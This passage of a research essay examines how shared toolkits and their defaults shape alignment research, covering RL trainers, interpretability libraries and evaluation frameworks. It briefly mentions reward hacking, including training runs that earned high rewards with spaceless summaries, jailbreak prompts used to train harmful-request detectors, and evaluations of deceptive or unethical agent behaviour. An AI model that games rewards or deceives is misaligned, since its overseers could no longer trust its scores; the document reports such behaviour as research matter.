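Maintainers may also be responding to their users' problems. In 12 threads, users complained that the program generating answers and the program training the model gave the same tokens different probabilities. Twenty papers mentioned this mismatch in their abstracts, and three of their methods reached the toolkits. Sparse reward, where the model too rarely earns any reward to learn from, appeared in 218 abstracts but in none of the complaints Pan found. Four of those papers' methods reached the toolkits. This comparison rests on few complaints, because only 48 of 7,075 threads reported any training failure.

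### Inclusion, use and alignment

Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters to see which of the toolkits' methods developers had used in large training runs. REINFORCE++, a method related to REINFORCE that five of the seven toolkits offer, appears in none of the reports. GSPO and clip-higher are each described as part of the training in one report. Only four reports name one of the seven toolkits, and most of the others describe in-house systems, so the developers of these models could use methods that no toolkit offered.

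The pool also leaves out DPO and related methods, work that only trains reward models, and methods that mainly teach one model to imitate another, so the 2.3 percent rate can't be applied to alignment proposals in general.

Even within reinforcement learning, the methods that spread widely have little to do with what a model should value. Pan's catalogue lists 13 training failures that its methods address, including unstable updates, answers that grow too long and a loss of variety, but not reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. GDPO, which scales several rewards separately before combining them, comes closest to addressing an alignment concern, and three toolkits include it. Few methods that address such concerns may be available to toolkits, since a paper about reward hacking could fall outside the definition of a general method.

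### The missing study of follow-up research

None of this shows whether including a method in a toolkit changes what researchers study next. Testing that would require counting later papers in which other researchers run the method in their experiments. Citations would be a poor substitute because researchers can cite a method without running it.

The simplest design would match each included method with several excluded ones from the same quarter that resemble it in model size, type of change, authors' affiliations and early attention. If $y$ is the average number of follow-up papers in six months, the estimated effect of inclusion is

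$$\big(y_{\text{included}}^{\text{after}}-y_{\text{included}}^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(y_{\text{excluded}}^{\text{after}}-y_{\text{excluded}}^{\text{before}}\big)$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the date of inclusion, and each excluded method uses the date of its match. Suppose follow-ups rise from 2 to 9 for included methods and from 2 to 5 for their matches. Inclusion would then account for four of the seven extra papers, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown equally.

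Comparing follow-up work before and after inclusion is hard when toolkits add methods quickly. GSPO was included three days after publication, which is too soon for anyone to have written a follow-up paper. Slower cases are more useful, such as GVPO, which entered verl after eight months, A2PO, which entered TRL after about a year, and VAPO, which entered NeMo-RL after 14 months. Even then, the study would have to check whether follow-ups had begun to increase before inclusion.

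Methods in unanswered pull requests would make a better comparison group than excluded papers in general. Each had a supporter who wrote the code, as the accepted methods did, and some may have been left out only because no maintainer had time to review them. But there are few of these methods, and a single success like GSPO could dominate an average over 37 included methods.

Another design would compare use of the same method across toolkits, so that differences in merit between methods could not affect the result. Every toolkit in the study except TRL includes dynamic sampling. If toolkits influence research, groups already using verl should have adopted dynamic sampling more often than similar groups already using TRL, and the difference should have appeared after verl added it. Limiting the comparison to groups that chose their toolkit before then would exclude those that switched to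 verl to get the method.

Maintainers could produce the clearest evidence by adding a backlog of acceptable methods in random order. Pan has published the inclusion dates and the record of proposals, so the main work left for the other designs is to read the later papers and record which methods and toolkits they used.

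## Experiments on implementations and defaults

It is hard to test whether toolkits change what people study. Testing whether their settings change results is much easier, because a researcher can alter one setting, retrain the model and compare the results. Several groups have done this for PPO and GRPO. Some of the settings they tested affected results more than the choice of algorithm did, though papers often don't report them.

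### The unlisted parts of PPO

PPO became known for outscoring trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. PPO replaced that limit with clipping, and most people credited clipping for the better scores. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's standard code and found nine extras in the code that the paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, lowered the learning rate during training on some tasks, and set the network's starting weights in a special way. The TRPO code that people compared it with lacked these extras, so the usual comparison tested clipping and the extras together.

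Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the extras by training three simulated robots to move, using each algorithm with and without the extras. Each number is the average reward over at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
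| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, PPO with extras beats TRPO without them by 470 points, but by only 47 when both have them. On Humanoid, PPO with extras beats TRPO without them by 220 points, but loses by 224 when both have them. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm made no significant difference once the extras were equal. That goes too far for Humanoid, where the confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO with extras are far apart. Tuning may also partly explain TRPO's win there, since the team searched for the best set of extras for TRPO but gave PPO OpenAI's standard set.

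Clipping had less effect than people thought. The new and old policies are identical at the first step on each batch, so clipping does nothing there, and how far the policy moves depends on details such as the learning rate. PPO with well-chosen extras and no clipping beat PPO with clipping and no extras on all three robots. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that clipping was also unnecessary for training language models.

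A researcher who coded a new algorithm from its formula and tested it against OpenAI's PPO would therefore have given PPO an advantage. The new algorithm could have performed worse even if its central idea was better.

### Reproducing OpenAI's summaries

RLHF has even more of these details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts and listed 25 details of the data, models and training in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, and used the same learning rate for every stage, whereas OpenAI had tuned a separate rate for each. The two larger models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

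Training programs fill short examples with a padding token so that all examples in a batch have the same length, and they exclude that token from the loss. Many people use the end-of-text token as the padding token. The program then excludes the real endings too, so the model doesn't learn to stop. A researcher who measured the length of its answers might attribute the length to human preferences rather than to the padding.

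Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the network gives the same token a different probability each time it runs. PPO's ratio $\rho$ is then no longer 1 at the start of an update, even though the policy hasn't changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore switched dropout off. They also tested an optional step called reward whitening, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often.

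Even a careful reader could not have recovered all of this from the original paper. The paper and OpenAI's code even seem to disagree about the initial weights of the reward model's output layer. Huang and colleagues attributed this to a typo and followed the code, but the paper and code agree if the paper gives a variance and the code gives a standard deviation.

Chance can affect results as much as any setting. Two of the runs with the smallest model earned high rewards by writing summaries with no spaces between words, and GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. A researcher who changed a default and trained only once with each setting could easily mistake such a failure for an effect of the change.

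### Dividing by length

Both of these studies looked for details missing from a paper, but one of the problems with GRPO is in the published formula itself. The formula averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group, so if answer $i$ has $L_i$ tokens, each token has a weight proportional to $A_i/L_i$.

Suppose a group contains two right answers of 200 tokens each, a wrong answer of 100 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. The right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones of −1. Each token in the short wrong answer then has a weight of −1/100, and each token in the long one has a weight of −1/1,000. Both wrong answers receive the same total penalty, but training discourages each token of the long one only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

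*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may partly explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning first, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Some of the growth may have come from wrong answers getting longer rather than from the model learning to think harder.

DeepSeek's formula for GRPO divides by answer length, so a toolkit that does the same is only following the formula. PPO's formula has no such division, yet *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found one in every popular open-source PPO implementation it examined, including OpenRLHF's, and cites TRL as a typical example. The developers either copied one another or all found it natural to average over an answer. A researcher who saw answers grow under both PPO and GRPO in these libraries might have concluded that reinforcement learning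 in general makes answers longer.

The bias's effect on final scores is less clear. A later paper attributes gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to removing the bias. But it measures these gains against two finished models from other projects, so other differences in training may explain part of them.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

One remedy is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives every token equal weight, but it can also make the average advantage nonzero. In the example, 1,100 of the 1,500 tokens belong to wrong answers, so the average advantage per token is (400 − 1,100)/1,500, or −0.47. The average would be zero if each answer counted equally.

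In theory a constant like this is harmless, because adding the same number to every advantage doesn't change the expected update as long as the answers come from exactly the policy that the trainer is updating. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied what happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the answers come from a different policy.

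The usual cause is truncated sampling. To avoid strange outputs, text-generating programs often choose only from the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k), or from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (top-p). The trainer, however, computes probabilities as though every token had been available. If $\pi$ is the policy's distribution over the next token, $\mu$ the sampler's, $c$ the constant in the advantages and $\eta$ the learning rate, the constant changes the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) by an expected

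$$\Delta z=\eta\,c\,(\mu-\pi)$$

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler keeps only the first two. The sampler's probabilities are then 0.667, 0.333 and 0, so $\mu-\pi$ is +0.067, +0.033 and −0.1. When $c$ is negative, as in the example with long wrong answers, the update lowers the probabilities of the first two tokens and raises that of the third. The third token never appears in an answer, so the training data provide no evidence for raising its probability. Many such updates spread probability over unlikely tokens until the text degrades. A positive $c$ has the opposite effect and makes the model more and more predictable.

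How developers treat answers that reach the length limit before they are finished can determine the sign of $c$, although the two appear unrelated. Some developers mark these answers wrong and train on them. Others leave them out of the loss but still count them as zeros in the group's average. In Wang and colleagues' runs on a model with 2 billion parameters, marking these answers wrong made the model's predictions more spread out under truncated sampling, and leaving them out of the loss made the predictions more concentrated. Without truncated sampling, the difference between the two rules was about 3 percent as large. A paper that compared the rules using a toolkit that truncates sampling could have reported a large, repeatable difference that came almost entirely from the sampler.

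The effect on accuracy can also be large. Wang and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 78.7 percent of held-out mathematics problems, and trained it for ten more steps under five conditions, with four seeds each.

| Sampling | Correction | Accuracy after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | none | 75.3% |
| Truncated | make the average advantage per token zero | 83.5% |
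| Truncated | compute probabilities over the sampler's tokens only | 84.2% |
| Exact | none | 84.0% |
| Exact | make the average advantage per token zero | 84.2% |

Before rounding, the two corrections under truncated sampling gained 8.2 and 8.8 points over the uncorrected run. The gains were positive with every seed, but the 95 percent interval for the larger one runs from 2.6 to 15.1 points. The starting model had also gone through 20 steps of uncorrected training, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. Under exact sampling there was nothing to correct, and zeroing the average made almost no difference.

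Ten steps were too few to distinguish the two corrections. In longer runs on the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy without a correction fell to zero by step 50. Zeroing the average advantage only delayed the decline, but with the sampler's own probabilities, accuracy was still 69.2 percent at step 100. The standard remedy for a mismatch is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. This left 98 percent of the effect in place, because reweighting sampled tokens cannot make up for tokens that are never sampled.

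The size of the problem depends on the model. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different family, shifted in the same directions, but only by about an eighth as much. All these runs used automatic checks of mathematics answers, so they don't show how much the mismatch would matter with a learned reward model.

Wang and colleagues also surveyed the code of 19 trainers. Most, including TRL's, verl's and OpenRLHF's, now sample without truncation by default. ROLL still truncates, with a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50, and doesn't correct for it. Older material, namely recipes from TRL versions 0.16 and 0.17 and Unsloth's GRPO notebooks, also truncated the sampling, so users who ran it unchanged could have had the mismatch without choosing it.

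Readers often can't tell from a paper whether this happened. In Wang and colleagues' main sample of 105 reports and recipes, 50 didn't disclose how they sampled during training. Of the other 55, seven had an uncorrected mismatch, which shows that an unreported setting with a potentially large effect does reach published work.

### Several algorithms called GRPO

Even when a paper names its algorithm, readers may not know which variant it used. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports using GRPO, but its formula divides by the group's total tokens, while DeepSeek's divides by each answer's length. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) counts five variants in TRL's GRPO configuration alone: four forms of the loss, and an option to compute the ratio $\rho$ for whole answers instead of single tokens.

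The default variant also depends on the toolkit. Masters and colleagues report that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF differ in how they average the loss, whether they skip groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and whether they clip increases and decreases in probability at different limits. Defaults also change over time, so "GRPO with TRL's default settings" refers to a different algorithm after TRL's switch to token averaging in August 2025.

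Toolkits can also differ in how they handle errors, which is easy to miss. Verifiers, a library from the company Prime Intellect, gives an answer a reward of 0 if the program that checks it crashes. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but the check crashes on the last one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their average is 0.75. Subtracting the average gives the last answer an advantage of −0.75 and the others 0.25 each, so training discourages one right answer and encourages the other three. Without the crash, all four advantages would be 0 and the group would have no effect.

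Readers would rarely learn about such crashes. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts next to the headline score. They propose that researchers publish each result with a "rollout card" containing a record of what the model did, the rule used to score that record, and a list of anything the score left out.

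A rollout card would let researchers recalculate a score under another rule, but it would not show what a different training default would have done. A model trained with a different loss would have written different answers, so someone would have to train it again. For that they need the exact version of the toolkit and the value of every setting, including those left at their defaults. A list of only the settings the researcher changed is not enough if the defaults are later updated. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) follows a similar practice, linking each reported number to a manifest of the run, and has a chapter on pinning software versions. Saving the full configuration takes little effort, since a program can do it automatically.

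### Comparing methods in one codebase

If differences in code can hide or imitate differences between algorithms, the obvious solution is to implement all the algorithms in the same code, as Li did. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) similarly proposes ROLL as a common framework for combining and benchmarking reinforcement learning methods.

Common code removes one source of error, but every method then shares the code's remaining flaws, which can still make comparisons misleading. For example, if two ways of averaging the loss are both tested with ROLL's default sampler, the comparison could come out differently than it would under exact sampling, because each way produces a different average advantage per token.

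Using the same settings for every method doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. At all three model sizes, DPO was worse than the reward models at predicting which summary people preferred. But they set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.05 to match their PPO runs, and that value is below the typical range for DPO given in Hugging Face's older documentation. A fairer design would tune each method separately with the same budget and report how the ranking changes over a range of reasonable settings.

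These experiments give good evidence that defaults can alter results, but they can't show that defaults alter the choice of topic, because the experimenters picked the topic before they started. Altered results could still affect that choice. For example, a group whose first PPO runs fail because of the setup, as Xu and colleagues' did, might give up on PPO. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask researchers about the projects they dropped, since failed first attempts seldom appear in papers.

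### The case for shared code

Private code has bugs too, and fewer people look for them, so these errors are not necessarily a reason for researchers to write their own. In 2025 a user of verl reported that its trainer and its text generator were splitting the same conversations into tokens differently. The trainer was inserting empty thinking sections that the model had not written, so the two token sequences differed by tens of tokens. Masters and colleagues count six users who independently reproduced the problem, and verl has a check for such mismatches. A group with a private trainer would have had to find the same bug without help from outside users.

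If three groups replicate an experiment with the same library, a bug in that library can make all three agree on a wrong answer. Three separate programs would probably disagree, but they are not a complete safeguard. In the case of the length bias, developers of different libraries had all made the same choice.

Fixes for sampler mismatch spread quickly, though not everywhere. In October 2026, contributors to torchtitan, a PyTorch training library, made it reject top-p values below 1. Twelve days later, TRL's developers added an automatic correction to one of its GRPO trainers. NeMo-RL also corrects for top-k and top-p automatically. TRL's main GRPO trainer had no correction when Wang and colleagues surveyed it, so a user who turned on truncation there would still have had the problem. verl and Unsloth offer a correction but leave it off by default. If their maintainers turned it on by default,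 it would also protect users who don't know they need it.

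## Interpretability and evaluation libraries

Many alignment researchers don't train models. Some study how trained models work internally, and others test how models behave. Both groups rely on shared libraries, so if toolkits narrow research in general, similar effects should appear in their work. Some of these effects do appear, though in interpretability the libraries seem to influence which models people study more than which methods they use.

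### Reading and editing a model's activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms that a trained model has learned. They examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. The best-known library for this work is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda wrote after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its documentation, *Transformer Lens*, Nanda recalls finding excellent open software for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. He borrowed heavily from the interface of Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. He wanted to make the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible.

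TransformerLens loads a model, saves any activation the user asks for, and lets the user change activations while the model runs. One common experiment is activation patching. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", it predicts "John". The researcher saves the activations from the first text, runs the second text, and swaps in the saved activation of a single component. If $d$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", the effect of the swap is

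$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{second}}}{d_{\text{first}}-d_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 3 on the first text, −3 on the second, and 1.5 on the second after the swap. The effect is 0.75, so this component restores three quarters of the difference. Researchers used experiments like this to map a set of components that together choose the right name in GPT-2 Small. Such a set is called a circuit.

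TransformerLens saves less programming than a PPO trainer does. In *NNsight and NDIF*, which presents a rival library, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) show that setting three neurons to a fixed value takes six lines in ordinary PyTorch and three in NNsight. Much of the saving from TransformerLens comes from giving matching parts of different models the same name. Each model's own code arranges and names its parts differently, but with TransformerLens a researcher can reuse an experiment on another model by changing little more than the model's name.

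### Why researchers still study GPT-2

Interpretability researchers mostly study weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25 percent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored 40 percent or less, although much better open models were available for part of that time. They suggest that engineering barriers may be partly to blame. They had some reason to favour this explanation, because they also offer a remedy, a shared service that runs experiments on very large models remotely. Another possible reason is that small models are cheaper and faster to study, whatever the software.

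TransformerLens made newer models harder to study because, until 2026, its developers had to rewrite every new architecture inside the library. Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged behind the field and that requests for particular models piled up. Version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps Hugging Face's own code instead of replacing it, and covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

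Researchers kept using GPT-2 Small after TransformerLens supported a much stronger model, so missing support doesn't explain why it has lasted so long. The replication study *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used the library to run both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) still used GPT-2 Small for three of its circuit-finding tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied the same model on a name-choosing task, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with its compressed version, DistilGPT-2.

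A better explanation for the concentration on GPT-2 Small is that researchers have already worked out several of its circuits. To check whether a new circuit-finding method works, they have to test it where the answer is known. Each circuit found in GPT-2 Small makes the model more useful for the next test, and the same feedback keeps alignment researchers training old Llama models on UltraFeedback. Concentration on one model also isn't unique to TransformerLens users. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) attribute the dominance of Google's BERT in studies of syntax mainly to its early release, strong performance and versatility.

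GPT-2 Small is a sensible model for checking a method, but studying it is a poor way to learn about current models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it among four models but warns that its mechanisms may be qualitatively different from those of larger models. Adding newer models only partly solves this problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that companies and laboratories train models for their own purposes, so even all the available models together are not a representative sample of possible models.

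### A default in the loader

The old TransformerLens loader also altered the model's weights by default, which was easy to miss. These changes preserve the model's predictions but make the weights easier to analyse. One change shifts the logits so that they average zero. In a model with a three-token vocabulary, logits of 5, 3 and 1 would become 2, 0 and −2. The gaps between them stay the same, so the probabilities do too, and the patching experiment above would give the same answer. But a researcher who reported the logit of a single token would get a different number from someone who used Hugging Face's version of the model.

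TransformerLens's old loader preserved the original Hugging Face weights only when weight processing was turned off, although the 2025 replication study describes the library as preserving them. The new loader in version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old behaviour. This default is safer, but some intermediate values may change when an old project moves to the new loader. Nobody seems to have measured how often these differences have affected a published conclusion.

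### Sparse autoencoders and the models they cover

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to solve this by rewriting an activation $x$ as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of learned features. A common version is

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$$

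ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f$ lists how active each feature is. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second pushes most of the features to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) surged after Anthropic published promising results in *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and the tools came afterwards. In 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small. He also started SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading ones that other people have trained. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse SAE features without writing code.

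Anthropic then built on these sets. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs, which partly trace how a model got from a prompt to its next word. The library uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing the input. The first examples were on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and the Gemma transcoders came from the Gemma Scope project.

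Releases of trained SAEs favour particular models much more strongly than a PPO trainer does. A trainer works on many models, but an SAE works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, or a close relative. Supporting a different model means training new SAEs, possibly for every layer, which takes a lot of compute as well as programming. A university group that wants to use SAEs therefore has a strong reason to pick a model that already has them.

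*Pando* (2026) is an example of this. To test whether interpretability methods can uncover the rule behind a model's decisions, the team trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a known rule. They chose Gemma-2-2B because it allowed fast experiments and worked with Gemma Scope and the circuit tracer. Speed might have been reason enough to use a small model, but it doesn't explain the choice of this one, which was almost two years old by then. So DeepMind's choice of a model for its SAEs helped decide which model Anthropic supported, and both decisions influenced a later study.

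### Google DeepMind's doubts about SAEs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They compared SAEs with the obvious alternative, a linear probe. This simple classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, some of which hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. They then tested both on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

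They expected SAEs to help here because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ also did worse than one trained on $x$, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information that the task needed.

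The released tools contributed to the poor result. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on real chat answers. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe, though they still performed worse than it did. A researcher who used the released SAEs unchanged would have underestimated SAEs, just as an unsuitable default can make a training method look worse than it is.

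Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in settings where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, and found that adding them to ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly fooled by promising results that vanished once they looked hard for a strong baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

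This last result matters because DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team writes that it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* because it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of features. This measure is easy to get because it comes straight from the training loss. The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. One example is giving a model a hidden objective and asking researchers who don't know what it is to find it.

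Nanda's team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now tries simple methods first, an approach it calls "pragmatic interpretability". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simpler methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes becoming "a big convert to probes".

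### Whether the field dropped a well-tooled method

Disappointing results led DeepMind's team to reduce its work on SAEs less than a year after it released one of the largest sets of them. The team had put a lot of work into the method and had all the tools it needed, so this is good evidence against lock-in, at least for that group.

The rest of the field has changed less. Smith and colleagues thought interpretability researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they didn't want everyone to stop. Google DeepMind has since published Gemma Scope 2, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) cites. A November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still devotes a large part to SAEs and their relatives, and lists the pragmatic approach as one of six research orientations. Continuing to use SAEs isn't necessarily a mistake, since the negative results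 mostly concern finding concepts that people can already name. Using an SAE for that task because the library makes it easy would be a much clearer case of lock-in. Nobody has counted SAE papers by purpose before and after 2025, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

An earlier shift in research interest happened faster. Graichen and colleagues found 27 studies from 2022 that used probes to look for syntax in BERT-like models, but only 11 from 2023, after an influential critique of probing. Some of this drop may reflect researchers moving from BERT to GPT-style models. Nanda's enthusiasm for probes also suggests that the critics had shown only that people were drawing the wrong conclusions from probes, not that the method was useless.

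SAEs seem to have become popular more because researchers imitated a leading laboratory than because software was available. DeepMind's team took up the method after Anthropic's results and built its own tools. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that mechanistic interpretability dominated for so long because the community revered a star researcher. The released SAEs probably mattered more to people outside the large laboratories, who couldn't have trained them. Another commenter worries that the new approach, which judges every project by its practical payoff, could discourage the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific discoveries. If so, even a good set of shared proxy tasks could narrow what the field studies.

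### What evaluation libraries make easy

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which runs a model on standard benchmarks from a single command. It suits fixed questions with short answers. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is more flexible. Users build an evaluation from a dataset, a "solver" that controls how the model works on each problem, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The solver can let the model use tools over many steps, so Inspect can test agents as well as question answering.

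The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect also lists over 200 evaluations that other people have written, and running one takes little more than its name and the name of a model. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal for the main collection, argues that without the collection, evaluators would have to use research code that nobody maintains. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes how a volunteer rewrote MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of how often agents act unethically in pursuit of a goal, so that evaluators would be more likely to run it on new models. Counting how many evaluators used MACHIAVELLI before and after the rewrite would show whether it had that effect.

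### Three scores for one model

Evaluation libraries can give the same model different scores on the same multiple-choice test. In June 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran MMLU: the benchmark's original code, Stanford's HELM, and lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used.

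| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA beat Falcon by almost eight points with the original code and lost by about four with the harness. The programs worded the prompts slightly differently and used different rules for deciding what the model had answered. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the most likely next token, whatever it was, and marked the answer wrong if it wasn't the right letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the whole answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

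Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.25, C 0.20, and the word "The" 0.30. The original code marks the model right because B is the most likely letter. HELM marks it wrong because "The" is more likely than B. The harness multiplies each letter's probability by the probability of the answer text that follows it. If the text has a probability of 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, then B scores 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and C scores 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the harness marks the model wrong for choosing C. All three rules are defensible, but a score means little unless readers know which rule produced it. EleutherAI later changed the harness to follow the original code.

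### METR's move to Inspect

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided a more recent comparison when it switched from Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023 and used to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports estimates for five models on the same tasks in both the old and new frameworks.

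| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The models rank in the same order in both frameworks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95 percent interval for Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect runs from 71 to 437 minutes. In paired tests on the tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspects that the difference comes from the scaffold, which is the prompts and software that let a model act as an agent. When METR ran three of the models on a revised set of tasks, the two frameworks gave almost the same results. The choice of framework therefore mattered much less here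 than it did for MMLU in 2023, and less than METR's choice of tasks.

METR has given few public reasons for switching from Vivaria to Inspect, beyond describing Inspect as widely adopted. METR's *Vivaria* recommends Inspect for new projects and says METR is winding down work on new Vivaria features. The switch meant giving up some convenient functions. According to *Comparison with Inspect*, Vivaria let people rate and comment on the actions an agent was considering at each step. METR has since built *Hawk* on top of Inspect to run evaluations on cloud computers and store the results.

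Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explained a similar decision in much more detail in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It had found converting its evaluations for partners' software painful, and it didn't want to solve the same engineering problems as everyone else. But it worried about losing control over the design, waiting longer for new features, and spending weeks on migration. It decided to adopt Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect's developers often added a feature by the morning after Apollo asked for it. Apollo also expects the benefits to grow as more people use the same framework, which is the feedback in Arthur's model.

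Both organisations were able to replace frameworks they had built to suit their own needs. But their moves leave more of the field depending on one framework, which makes that framework's effects harder to detect. METR could compare Vivaria with Inspect only because it still had both. After changing frameworks, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because the oldest ones would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so its long-term trend now combines old and new measurements.

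### Automated auditing

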